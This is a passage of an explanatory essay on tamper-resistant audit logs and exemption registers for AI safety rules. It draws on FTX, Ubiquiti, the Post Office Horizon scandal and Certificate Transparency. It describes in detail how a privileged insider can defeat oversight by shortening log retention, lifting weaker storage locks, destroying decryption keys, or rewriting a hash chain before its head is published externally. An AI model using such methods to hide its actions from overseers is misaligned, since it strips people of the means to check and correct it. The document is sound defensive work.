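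The exemption became public only after the money was gone. After a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet on 2 November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. CryptoSlate's *Alameda had $65B artificial credit line, 43,000% more than FTX market makers* describes a later filing in the bankruptcy case that included a sample of the code.

An independent reader might not have objected in August 2019, when the limit was small and the market-making explanation was credible. In 2020 the $200 million negative balance would have been much harder to explain, and the losses would still have been far smaller. By 2022, applying the liquidation rule to Alameda would probably not have recovered the money. Much of its collateral was in tokens that FTX had issued, and the SEC argued that selling large amounts of them would have driven down their price.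 The rule also would not have protected the deposits that customers had wired to Alameda's bank accounts.

### Approved exemptions for AI models

AI developers have good reasons to grant exemptions. A security company may need to use a model to analyse malicious code, which ordinary accounts can't do. Evaluators testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack learn little if a classifier blocks their requests before the model answers. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, as it had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

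FTX denied that any customer had special treatment, whereas Anthropic announced that two versions exist. But the announcement doesn't show which accounts have the looser version. If an employee added an unapproved account, only someone with access to the list of accounts could find it.

The defence is a register of exemptions, a single record of every account, user or model for which a safety rule does not fully apply. FTX's records suggest what it should contain:

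| Field | What existed at FTX | What an AI developer should record |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | A setting on Alameda's accounts | The organisation and its accounts, with any financial or personal tie to the approver |
| Scope | No check for funds, no liquidation, and a limit that rose to about $65 billion | The model, the safeguards lifted, the permitted uses and any limit on volume |
| Reason | A vague title on a code change | A task specific enough for a reviewer to judge whether it needs the exemption |
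| Approver | Nobody in the code history; Wang named Bankman-Fried in court | A named person with no stake in the beneficiary |
| Expiry date | None known | The date on which the safeguards return unless someone approves the exemption again |
| Outside reader | None before the collapse | A named party with access to both the register and the live settings |

Widening an exemption should count as creating a new one, with its own reason and approval. Otherwise a modest exemption can grow, as Alameda's did, while the register still shows only its original, harmless scope. Expiry dates will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, such as an evaluation that runs late, but a reminder a week earlier would prevent most of these interruptions.

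The outside reader's main task is to compare the register with the settings the servers actually use. An account with reduced safeguards but no register entry is a bypass, or at least a mistake that somebody must explain. A reader who sees only the register must rely, as FTX's investors did, on the people who grant exemptions to disclose them all. The comparison should include the developer's own staff and test accounts, since FTX exempted a company that its founders owned.

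The reader should also see how beneficiaries use their access. Wang could compare Alameda's debt with FTX's revenue. An AI account with reduced safeguards builds up no such balance, and one harmful request may matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. The reader therefore needs at least a sample of the requests, or summaries where the contents are confidential, to check against the approved reason for the access.

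A developer could publish the number of current exemptions and the safeguards they lift, and show the names only to the outside reader. Publishing the whole register could reveal customers' confidential work and show attackers which accounts are worth stealing.

A register would not have stopped Bankman-Fried from approving Alameda's exemption himself, since that would have required controls on executives. But he would have had to either sign an entry that favoured his own firm or leave an exemption in FTX's database that the register did not record. A company that chooses its own outside reader for the register may choose a lenient one unless the law requires an independent audit.

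## Ubiquiti: an administrator who shortened the life of the logs

FTX's code history was preserved, and a jury saw it. At Ubiquiti, a maker of routers and other networking equipment, an administrator changed a setting so that some of the logs containing evidence against him would be deleted within a day.

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer who joined Ubiquiti in August 2018, administered its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account. In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, he used his access to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2023). Slashdot's *Former Ubiquiti Dev Charged For Trying To Extort His Employer* dates the AWS access to 10 December and the copying of hundreds of code repositories from GitHub to 21 and 22 December.

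In January 2021, while on the team Ubiquiti had assigned to investigate the breach, Sharp sent the company an anonymous ransom note, posing as an outside hacker. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and identify a supposed backdoor into Ubiquiti's systems. Ubiquiti refused, and he published some of the files. The FBI searched his home on 24 March. Days later he posed as a whistleblower and told the press that an unknown hacker had gained full control of Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. The company's share price fell by about a fifth.

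Sharp pleaded guilty on 2 February 2023 to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that she rejected his claim that the theft had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill". The official releases call his employer only "Company-1", but SecurityWeek's *Former Employee Accused of Being Behind Ubiquiti Hack* says it is clearly Ubiquiti.

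Prosecutors treated Sharp's changes to log retention as damage to the company's computers. The indictment, which Slashdot quotes, accuses him of applying "one-day lifecycle retention policies" to certain AWS logs. The press release on his sentence confirms that he altered log retention but does not give the retention period. The one-day figure was never tested at trial, although Sharp pleaded guilty to the damage charge.

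### What a shorter retention period does

Companies routinely delete old logs because storage costs money. An administrator sets a retention period in days, and the storage service deletes each log file once it is older than that. An administrator who shortens the period from 365 days to 1 doesn't have to forge or delete any entries by hand, because the service soon deletes almost a year of logs and then deletes each new file after about a day.

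In the earlier example, where an administrator raised a classifier threshold overnight, one-day retention would delete both log entries within a day or two. If the administrator then restored the original retention period, the settings page would also look normal.

A hash chain gives little protection here, because expiry removes the oldest entries and leaves the links between the rest intact. A reader can see that the log starts on Tuesday but needs another source to know that it should start a year earlier. Outsiders who keep earlier hashes of a log can provide this information, as they do in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates.

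A retention period longer than a day can still protect an insider if the log entries expire before anyone reviews them. If the company reviews its logs monthly, two weeks can be short enough.

Missing logs also leave a company unable to say what happened in a breach. In January 2021 Ubiquiti told customers that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed their data, but that it couldn't rule this out. Security Boulevard's *Liar liar pants on fire* (2021) recounts that the supposed whistleblower later criticised Ubiquiti's logging as too poor to show what the intruders had reached. He may have been right, but he had helped to weaken the logging himself.

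Sharp knew AWS well because he had worked there before joining Ubiquiti. An insider may now need less expertise. The US Department of Justice has accused two men of deleting databases and event logs after a US government contractor dismissed them in February 2025. It alleges that they used an AI tool when they didn't know the necessary database commands.

### The records that identified Sharp

Sharp hid his internet address with Surfshark, a virtual private network (VPN) service. During the theft, his home internet connection failed. When it came back, his home internet address appeared in the records while he was copying repositories from GitHub, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*. GitHub's records were outside Ubiquiti's AWS account, so that account's retention settings did not affect them.

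The other main lead was payment records, which showed that Sharp had bought a Surfshark subscription in July 2020. He had told the FBI that he hadn't used the service before Ubiquiti discovered the breach. When agents confronted him with the purchase, he said that someone else must have used his PayPal account. The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company* describes investigators linking the attacker's connection to the subscription. The official account in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2021) mentions only the purchase. The purchase alone would be weak evidence, since Surfshark has many customers, but few of them could also have been using Sharp's home connection.

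Darknet Diaries, a podcast that partly dramatises the case, adds that at the time of the theft, Sharp's home router recorded a second laptop moving about as much data as the thief took. It also says a colleague had saved a message in which Sharp asked whether employees could claim the company's rewards for reporting security flaws. Neither detail is in the official releases.

Investigators identified Sharp partly by luck. Without the internet failure, they would have had evidence of a common VPN service and perhaps the router's records, but no direct link between the GitHub downloads and his home.

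Sharp also tried to frame his colleagues by changing the names on his sessions, the records of individual logins. Darknet Diaries puts the number at 18. A log can't reliably show who took an action if that person can choose or edit the name attached to it, so the login system should assign the identity. AWS, for example, lets a company require a "source identity" that stays with a session and the user can't change once set.

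The investigation was not independent because he was on the team, though choosing him was understandable, since he was responsible for the security of Ubiquiti's cloud systems. A company can start by listing everyone whose access would have allowed the breach, and keep them out of the investigation until it has cleared them. In a small company, that may exclude everyone who understands the system, which is a good reason to arrange outside help in advance.

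### Copying logs to a separate account

After the sentencing, *Whodunnit cybercrook gets 6 years for ransoming his own employer*, from the security company Sophos, recommended immutable logs and two independent authorisations for important operations. Neither measure covers where the logs are kept, which matters just as much.

Companies usually copy each entry, as soon as possible, to a separate cloud account that the main system's administrators can't enter. AWS can do this for the administrative actions in all of a company's accounts. According to Amazon's documentation, administrators of the individual accounts can see the copying but can't switch it off, and entries typically arrive within about five minutes. Someone in Sharp's position could still have the original log deleted sooner, but the separate account's settings would determine how long the copy is kept.

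For an AI company, the copied entries should include every change to a system prompt, classifier threshold or list of exemptions, as well as the classifier's decisions. Amazon's service records changes to Amazon's own settings but doesn't identify which numbers in a company's configuration file are safety thresholds, so the company has to build that logging itself.

Keeping logs in a separate account gives no protection if the same people run both accounts. According to Darknet Diaries, Sharp led Ubiquiti's whole cloud team, and many companies would have given someone in that job control of the log account too. Those who run the log account should have no power over safety rules, and those who can change safety rules should have at most read access to the copied logs. A few people will usually still have authority over both accounts, because large cloud customers manage all their accounts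 from a central one. An alert should go to someone else whenever one of them enters the log account.

Copying protects only the entries that the main system sends. An administrator may stop the log at its source or change the program so that it omits certain entries. The log account can detect a complete stop by treating silence as a fault, since a busy classifier that reports no decisions for ten minutes has either broken down or stopped logging. Finding selective omissions is harder and requires comparing the log with a second record.

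### Two strengths of lock

Write-once storage protects the copied logs from the people who run the log account. The large cloud companies offer it in two strengths, and people call both "immutable".

| Service | Lock that a privileged user can lift | Lock that no customer can lift before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 Object Lock | Governance mode: a user with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the file early | Compliance mode: no user can do either, including the root user, who has full control of the account |
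| Google Cloud Storage | A retention policy that the customer hasn't locked: an administrator can shorten or remove it | A locked policy: an administrator can lengthen it but not shorten or remove it |
| Microsoft Azure Blob Storage | An unlocked retention policy: an administrator can shorten or delete it | A locked policy: an administrator can lengthen it a limited number of times but not shorten or delete it |

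The weaker lock protects logs from accidents and from deletion by ordinary staff. Its protection against a privileged actor depends on how well the company controls who can lift it. An administrator who can grant permissions may be able to give themselves permission to lift the lock. When a company says its logs are immutable, an auditor should therefore ask which lock mode it uses and who has permission to bypass the lock.

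With the stronger lock, a deletion rule like Sharp's would not have destroyed logs already in storage. According to Amazon's documentation, such a rule can hide a locked file from an ordinary listing, but the file remains until the lock expires.

Files added later may have less protection. Amazon attaches a retention period to each file, and an administrator can still change the default for new files. If the administrator set that default to one day, existing logs would keep their original retention period, but new logs could be deleted after a day. Google's locked policy covers the whole storage container, so it applies to later files too.

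Amazon's documentation also gives one way to delete a file in compliance mode early, by closing the entire AWS account. Very few people should be able to do that, and none of them should be able to change safety rules. The customer must also trust the cloud company, which controls the machines. That risk is usually reasonable when the threat is the customer's own staff, but less so if the AI developer is also the cloud provider.

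With locked logs, Ubiquiti would probably have learned much more about what Sharp had reached on AWS. It might still not have been able to identify him from them, because he worked through a VPN and, according to Darknet Diaries, used shared credentials. A locked copy would have kept the original session names if Sharp changed them after the system had written them, but it would have contained the false names if he had chosen them from the start.

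### An alert when someone changes the logging

None of the published accounts mentions an alert when Sharp shortened the retention period. Changes to logging are rare enough in most companies for a person to check each one. The alert should cover at least these:

- a shorter retention period, even if it is still several months
- a log that stops or goes to a new destination
- a new permission to delete logs or lift a lock
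- a request to destroy a key that decrypts logs

The alert has to reach someone outside the team that runs the system, since at Ubiquiti the person responsible for cloud security was Sharp.

The message also has to lead to quick action. If an administrator cuts retention to one day on Friday night, someone who reads the message on Monday may be too late. An automatic response could copy the existing logs elsewhere and restore the old setting until a second person approves the new one. Lengthening the retention period needs no such approval, since the worst result is usually a higher bill.

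A company could also delay every reduction in log retention by 30 days. This would give colleagues time to object before the system deleted anything, and an honest administrator who wants to save on storage can normally wait a month.

### Storage costs and permanent mistakes

The cost of storage depends mostly on what the company records. Suppose an AI service handles 10 million requests a day and stores one kilobyte about each classifier decision. A year's records would take up about 3.65 terabytes and cost about $73 a month to store, at two cents per gigabyte per month. If the service stored whole conversations and documents, at 100 kilobytes per request, the cost would rise to about $7,300 a month. Records of changes to safety rules take up almost no space by comparison.

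Mistakes in locked storage are harder to accept because nobody can undo them until the lock expires. A programmer may accidentally log a password or a customer's medical details. The company can change the password and restrict who reads the file, but it can't delete the medical details. An administrator who types ten years instead of ten days commits the company to paying for ten years of storage. Amazon suggests trying out a retention period in governance mode before using compliance mode. Filtering out secrets before they enter the log also helps, but whoever controls the filter can use it to leave out other information.

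### Logs and the duty to erase personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many circumstances require a company to erase their personal data, and companies may not keep such data longer than they need it. A lock that nobody can lift can prevent a company from complying. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data needed for legal claims or that another law requires the company to keep, but these don't justify locking every conversation for years in case one becomes useful.

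The easiest solution is to log changes to safety rules separately, because those entries name staff but rarely customers. Staff have data rights too, but a company can justify keeping a record of who changed a safety rule much more easily than a record of everything its customers typed.

When the log must refer to a conversation, the company can lock only a hash of it, which exposes any later alteration, and keep the text in ordinary storage. After an erasure the hash remains, but no one can recover the conversation from it. An insider could destroy evidence by disguising the deletion as a customer's erasure request, so the company needs a locked record of each erasure and who approved it. Plain hashes protect short, predictable data such as phone numbers badly, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The company should therefore combine the data with a long random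 value before hashing, and delete that value together with the text.

The company can also encrypt each customer's entries with a separate key before locking them. To erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key, which leaves the locked file intact but makes those entries unreadable. This works only if every copy of the key is gone and the encryption remains secure for as long as the file exists.

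Destroying the encryption key for a log has the same effect on an investigation as shortening the log's retention period. If Sharp had controlled the keys to Ubiquiti's logs, he could have made the logs unreadable even if the files were locked. Amazon's key service waits at least seven days before deleting a key, and the company using the service can cancel the request during that time. Only someone who can neither change safety rules nor run the log account should be able to destroy keys, and that person should check that each request matches a customer's actual demand for erasure.

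## The Post Office Horizon system: a sealed log that hid who had acted

At Ubiquiti, even a locked log would have preserved false names if Sharp had chosen them before the system wrote its entries. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, had a similar weakness for many years. Its audit store was designed to prevent anyone from altering records later, but staff at Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, could add transactions to a branch's accounts that looked as if the branch had entered them.

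Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract to the Post Office. Horizon reached branches in about September 1999, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The system records stamp sales, bill payments, cash withdrawals and other transactions, about 6 million a day according to Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, Horizon compares the cash and stock that should be in the branch with what the sub-postmaster has counted.

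A sub-postmaster had to make up a shortfall of less than £150 immediately but could ask for time to pay a larger one. Horizon was deliberately designed without a button for disputing the figure. The branch couldn't trade in the next period until the sub-postmaster had completed a statement using Horizon's figures. An error in Horizon could therefore leave a sub-postmaster with a debt, which could lead to a criminal charge.

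Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry* reports that around 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted between 2000 and 2013. About 236 people went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act.

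More than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the High Court judge, Fraser, ruled on how Horizon worked and who could change its data.

### What Fujitsu staff could do to a branch's accounts

Fujitsu's Software Support Centre, a team of about 30 people in Bracknell, handled problems that the ordinary help desks couldn't solve. Experts for both sides agreed that Fujitsu needed remote access to do this. Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions, apply fixes that affected a branch's accounts, and rebuild a branch's data. They could do all of this without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. Post Office staff could also insert transactions, but only while physically in the branch.

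The most powerful form of access was a role named APPSUP. The experts agreed that its holder could do almost anything on Horizon. Fujitsu designed the role to be given to support staff temporarily, for emergencies, with approval and a log of each session. In practice the whole team had it for years. In an internal record from February 2011, support specialist Anne Chambers wrote, "When we go off piste we use appsup." Horizon's chief architect, Torstein Godeseth, took her to mean fixing problems that the team had no ready-made script for. According to another entry in the same record, the customer (the Post Office) was unaware of the problem.

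Richard Roll, who worked in the support team from 2001 to 2004, described the remote access in a witness statement of July 2016. Stephen Parker, the head of the team, told the court in writing that Fujitsu had no such access and that Roll's account was misleading, but Parker later corrected his statement.

In 2012 the Post Office hired the firm Second Sight to investigate complaints about Horizon. That September, Fujitsu's lead engineer, Gareth Jenkins, told Ian Henderson, a director of Second Sight, that Fujitsu occasionally used remote access. Henderson asked for the 2008 emails of seven Fujitsu employees to find out whether sub-postmasters had known about it, but he received only partial records, which were inconclusive. The Post Office ended Second Sight's appointment in March 2015.

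Fraser concluded that Fujitsu had tried to keep the extent of its powers from the court until shortly before the trial began in March 2019, nearly twenty years after branches started using Horizon. He thought Fujitsu might not have told the Post Office everything either. If so, the Post Office may have believed some of its own misleading public statements, but it could also have demanded the access records from Fujitsu, its supplier.

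### How a sealed record can accuse the wrong person

Before the trial, the parties disagreed over whether a sub-postmaster could recognise an inserted transaction by its counter number, which would be higher than 32. Fujitsu's witnesses then accepted Roll's account, and Godeseth confirmed that a transaction inserted as Roll described would look like the sub-postmaster's own.

Horizon Online, the version introduced in 2010, had a correction tool that recorded its insertions under the number 99. Anyone with powerful enough access could change the same database without the tool, so changes carried the marker only if staff chose to use the tool.

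A simplified example shows how sealing such a record can mislead an investigator:

1. A support engineer remotely inserts a £1,000 transaction through a branch's counter.
2. Horizon writes an entry that gives the branch as the source.
3. The system copies the entry to the audit store, where nobody can alter it.
4. Two years later, an investigator retrieves the entry and confirms that it is unchanged.
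5. The investigator concludes that someone in the branch entered the transaction.

The investigator correctly concludes that the entry is unchanged but misidentifies who made it, because the entry already had the wrong source when it reached the store. A stronger seal would preserve the same mistake and might make the investigator more confident in it.

The Post Office's computer expert, Robert Worden, called the audit store Horizon's "gold standard" and said it could contain only events that originated at the counter. Fraser accepted this description and called the audit data complete and accurate. But elsewhere in the judgment, he mentioned gaps and duplicates in the store and found that Fujitsu could insert transactions that looked like the branch's. Fraser's description is true only if "accurate" means that the store kept whatever reached it without changing it.

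The investigator could still have caught the mistake with a reliable record of what the engineer did. Fujitsu's logs of privileged access did not provide one:

| Period | What the logs recorded |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | Nothing; there were no such logs |
| 2009 to July 2015 | When a privileged user logged on and off, but not what they did |
| After July 2015 | More, but the experts agreed that it was still not useful evidence of remote access |

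Suppose a sub-postmaster asked in 2013 whether anyone at Fujitsu had changed her accounts on a particular afternoon. The log might show that an engineer was connected for twenty minutes, but not whether the engineer changed a balance. For an afternoon in 2005, there would be no log to consult. The question is undecidable in both cases under the test that Nian and colleagues propose, however well Fujitsu had sealed the logs.

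Fujitsu also kept change records, which describe some of the remote alterations. Fraser found that staff had written a substantial share of these records after the event, and that the person who raised a change was often also responsible for monitoring it. In one case involving foreign currency, the records show that staff meant to insert a message into a branch's data, but no copy of the message was available at trial, so the court could not establish exactly what staff put into the accounts.

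### Software faults and changes by staff

Most of the judgment's evidence about false shortfalls concerns software faults, which can occur without an insider. The experts compiled a table of 29 suspected bugs. Fraser accepted that 22 of them caused lasting effects on branch accounts, and by the end of the trial the Post Office conceded that 21 of the 29 existed.

One of these bugs appeared in June 2017. A customer paid £100 to top up an account, but the first attempt timed out and the sub-postmaster tried again. Horizon charged the branch £200. The counter's log contained both the failed attempt and the successful one, with times accurate to the millisecond. Fujitsu's note on the problem still offered "a user error" as a possible cause. In this case the log was good enough, but someone misread it.

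Nobody can say how many shortfalls came from changes by staff. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, counted 2,175 uses of APPSUP between 2009 and 2019, which Worden worked out to be about one each working day. Parker believed that nearly all of these were support work that didn't change transactions, but he had not examined the logs and couldn't rule out changes. His explanation is plausible, since a support team has many reasons to open a database, but the logs couldn't confirm it because they didn't record what people did.

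The insertions Fraser describes in the foreign currency cases were attempts to repair errors. In February 2009, for example, staff dealt with transactions that had lost some of their data and the matching half of their double entries. Godeseth explained that the repair had to correct both the Post Office's central accounts and the branch's own records, or the two would disagree. A well-meant repair can still leave a branch with the wrong balance, and Fraser noted that some of Fujitsu's fixes had introduced new problems.

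A complete record of privileged actions would have helped Fujitsu's staff as well as the sub-postmasters. If it had contained no change to the branch's data that month, investigators could have ruled out the support team and looked for a bug. Instead, Roll testified that when the team couldn't find a cause, it assumed the sub-postmaster was to blame.

### The best evidence, seldom read

Courts convicted sub-postmasters based on Horizon's figures, but not all of the false conclusions came from the sealed audit store. Fraser found that in disputes the Post Office generally relied on management data, a separate and less detailed set of records, without consulting the audit store. He called the audit data the best evidence available because only it recorded which keys someone had pressed in the branch.

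The difference mattered in October 2012, when the Post Office's management system, Credence, recorded the sub-postmaster at the Lepton branch as having reversed a customer's payment of a £76.09 phone bill. The Post Office charged him for it and he paid, but he denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. Jenkins then read the audit data and found that the sub-postmaster had not made the reversal.

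The keystrokes might also have exposed some remote insertions, since a transaction that nobody typed in the branch should have no matching keystrokes. They would have served as a version of the second record that Zhao recommends. Where the audit store had gaps, the absence of keystrokes would be less conclusive, because they could have been typed but be missing from the store.

The accountants Ernst & Young reported in 2011 that several user accounts, including some generic ones, could change the Credence reports used as audit evidence without a documented request, test or approval. Outside developers could also put uncontrolled changes into the live system. A sealed store offers little protection if investigators normally work from an editable report.

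Fujitsu charged the Post Office hundreds of pounds for each request for audit data above an annual allowance. The Post Office argued that checking this data for every correction to a branch's accounts would be disproportionate. Fraser agreed, because the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections a year, but he saw no good reason to avoid checking it when a sub-postmaster disputed a loss and faced suspension, dismissal or prosecution.

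### What the Post Office and Fujitsu said then and now

At trial the Post Office maintained that Horizon was robust and very unlikely to cause shortfalls, which it blamed on carelessness, mistakes or crime in the branches. Its barrister suggested that a sub-postmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. *Alan Bates and others v Post Office Limited Coyne 2 Report*, a table by the Post Office's solicitors, Womble Bond Dickinson, sets out their client's position on remote access. The Post Office conceded that Fujitsu could insert transactions in the old system but said it had found only one example, and it described changes by privileged users as "theoretically possible".

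The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has since found that employees of both organisations knew Horizon Online could show gains and losses that did not exist. Volume 1 of its final report, published in July 2025, mainly covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation, and leaves much of the question of responsibility to later volumes. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* describes the final report as still to come.

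The Post Office responded to Volume 1 by apologising "unreservedly" for the suffering it had caused. In its statement, Fujitsu (2025) apologised for its role but didn't mention remote access. The company had told Parliament in January 2024 that it was "morally obligated" to contribute to compensation. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal contribution* reported in May 2026 that Fujitsu had still paid nothing, while taxpayers had paid over £1.5 billion.

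Branches still use a version of Horizon. In 2019 the experts considered the version then in use far more reliable than earlier ones, but Williams has written that this assumption may no longer be fully justified. At the end of June 2026 the Post Office had not yet signed the contract for a replacement, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026).

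### What a log needs before anyone uses it against a person

AI companies also use logs to decide whom to blame. They may suspend a customer whose account sent forbidden requests, or dismiss an engineer whose login changed a safety rule. Horizon's failures suggest four requirements for logs used this way.

Each privileged user needs their own credentials. One of Fujitsu's change records includes an instruction for staff to log on to the branch database as "brdb", an account named after the database. A log of that session would identify the account but not the person using it. Staff should log in under their own names before they take on extra powers, and the log should record both the name and the role. An AI agent also needs its own credentials, because if it works through an engineer's login, its actions look like the engineer's.

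The log must record actions as well as log-ins. In the earlier example of the classifier threshold, a record that an administrator was connected from 03:14 to 03:16 is of little use without the old and new values. Recording whole sessions does not have to produce more than people can read. Fujitsu had about one APPSUP session each working day, so one reviewer could have read them all.

Changes by privileged users also need a marker that those users can't remove or avoid. An AI company's support engineer might open a customer's account to reproduce a fault and send a request that the safety rules forbid. If the log shows only the customer's account number, the company may ban the customer for something its own employee did. The system should take the engineer's identity from the login and include it in every copy and report. Staff could avoid Horizon's marker, the number 99, by making changes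 without the tool that added it.

An engineer with direct access to the database may be able to write an entry without any marker. The company can detect this by looking for changes that match neither a customer's request nor a session recorded in a log the engineer doesn't control.

Finally, the person accused needs access to the log. Sub-postmasters could see their transactions for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and could print them on a till roll. They couldn't see the keystroke record in the audit store or obtain it directly from Fujitsu. At the trial, one witness, Mr Patny, said that a £3,100 money transfer had doubled in the accounts, and the Post Office's barrister accused him of dishonesty. The Post Office had not produced the audit data that would have shown what Mr Patny typed, and Fraser rejected the accusation.

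Angela Burke, who worked in her husband's branch, had to find her own evidence. During a national Horizon failure in May 2016 she paid a customer £150, but the withdrawal didn't appear in the transaction log. She tracked down the customer, who still had his receipt, and went with him to his bank, which printed a statement showing the withdrawal. The Post Office then corrected the account. Fujitsu had already identified the fault from records the branch couldn't see. Few people would do this much work for £150, and in many disputes there is no customer who kept a receipt and is willing to help.

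An accused customer or employee should therefore receive the log entries about their own account, including any privileged access to it, free and before the company makes a final decision. The company should keep those entries until the dispute ends. It can remove other customers' data from the copy it provides, and if the log would reveal how to evade a safety rule, an independent expert can read the full version for the accused person. An expert may be needed anyway, since Fraser acknowledged that some sub-postmasters would not have understood the raw audit data.

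Access should extend to records of known faults. Fujitsu kept thousands of notes on errors in Horizon and disclosed about 5,000 of them in September 2019, months after the trial ended. Even with a perfect copy of her own transactions, a sub-postmaster might not have recognised a bug that Fujitsu had already seen in other branches.

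## Certificate Transparency: a log whose operator need not be trusted

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs, run by several organisations, in which anyone can read every entry. By contrast, sub-postmasters couldn't read Horizon's audit store, and the Post Office, which could order extracts from it, seldom did.

The logs hold certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, such as google.com. A browser checks a site's certificate before sending the site a password. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and they must first confirm that the applicant controls the site. An employee who skips this step, or an intruder in an authority's systems, can create a certificate for google.com that browsers will accept, because browsers trust many authorities and most of them can issue a certificate for any site. Before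 public logs existed, Google might never have found out about such a certificate.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate for weeks to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Google's Chrome browser displayed a warning because it had a built-in list of Google's keys, a protection very few other sites had. The interception came to light when a user in Iran asked about the warning on a Google help forum. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which was bankrupt within a month. The security firm Fox-IT investigated and found that DigiNotar had kept logs on servers the intruder controlled, and that someone had tampered with the logs.

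*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that certificate authorities submit every new certificate to a public log that can only grow, and that browsers eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in such a log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised the design and noted that it would work for any kind of data. A company could use it to record changes to its AI safety rules.

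### A hash chain under one person's control

In the earlier example, an administrator raised a classifier's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 at 03:15 and restored it at 09:00. Suppose the company's log of rule changes has eight entries. Entry 5 records the 03:15 change, with "none" in the approver field, and entry 8 records the return to 0.5. The others are routine.

In the log's hash chain, the hash for entry i is:

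h_i = H(h_(i-1) || entry_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which always produces 32 bytes, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first calculation uses a fixed starting value, h_0. The last hash, h_8, depends on all eight entries and is called the head of the chain.

Editing entry 5 alone would break the chain at h_5. But the formula is public, and the administrator controls the whole file. After putting a colleague's name in the approver field, the administrator can recalculate everything that follows:

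```
Original chain               Chain after the edit

h4                           h4   (unchanged)
h5 = H(h4 || entry 5)        h5' = H(h4  || edited entry 5)
h6 = H(h5 || entry 6)        h6' = H(h5' || entry 6)
h7 = H(h6 || entry 7)        h7' = H(h6' || entry 7)
h8 = H(h7 || entry 8)        h8' = H(h7' || entry 8)
```

Every link in the right-hand column is correct, so the chain still verifies. The four calculations take a computer far less than a millisecond. The file contains no sign of the edit. The head has changed from h8 to h8', but nobody can notice this without a copy of h8 from somewhere else.

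Cutting off the end of the log is even simpler because it requires no calculation. If the administrator deletes entries 5 to 8, the file ends at h4, which is the correct head for a chain of four entries, so the shortened log looks complete. Someone who had kept h8 and knew the log once had eight entries could show that four were missing.

An AI safety tool released in 2026 has both weaknesses, as its developers acknowledge. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents software that screens an AI agent's plans for editing human genomes and allows them, refuses them or flags them for review. The paper's abstract calls the tool's audit log "tamper-evident", but the section on the log explains that the same administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. That administrator can shorten the log, or rewrite it from any point and recalculate the chain. The chain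 therefore reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone with privileged access.

To close this gap, Ali and colleagues recommend publishing the head externally, for example in an append-only store that a second party holds. Their software can check a log against an externally stored head and entry count, but they don't run such a store. They also assume that an attacker can't write to the audit store, and they leave the operator's choice of thresholds out of scope. These limits are reasonable for a research tool meant to stop dangerous plans, but a company that installed it because it was described as "tamper-evident" would have no protection against its own administrators until someone else held the head.

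Mixing a secret key into each hash, which BioFirewall also supports, helps against someone who can edit the log file but doesn't have the key. But an administrator who runs the logging program can probably get the key. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a partial solution in which the logging machine replaces its key after every entry and destroys the old one. Someone who takes over the machine at 03:00 can't forge earlier entries. The first key has to stay on a separate, trusted machine, so this method also depends on something the administrator can't reach.

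The idea of keeping the head elsewhere is older still. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records by their hashes to prove when a document existed. A company that grew out of their work printed its hashes in the *New York Times*. A forger who wanted to backdate a record would have had to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

### How often to send the head outside

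A head protects only the entries that existed when the outside party received it. Suppose the company sends its current head to an auditor every hour, on the hour. The administrator raises the threshold at 03:15, and the software writes entry 5. Until 04:00 the administrator can still edit or delete that entry, and the 04:00 head will match the altered log. After 04:00, any change to entry 5 will conflict with the hash the auditor holds, which the administrator can't change.

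With hourly heads, the administrator could therefore raise the threshold at 03:05, restore it at 03:50 and remove both entries before the auditor received a hash that covered them. The company can leave less time for this by sending a new head after every change to a safety rule. It is even safer to let a change take effect only after the auditor has acknowledged a head that includes it.

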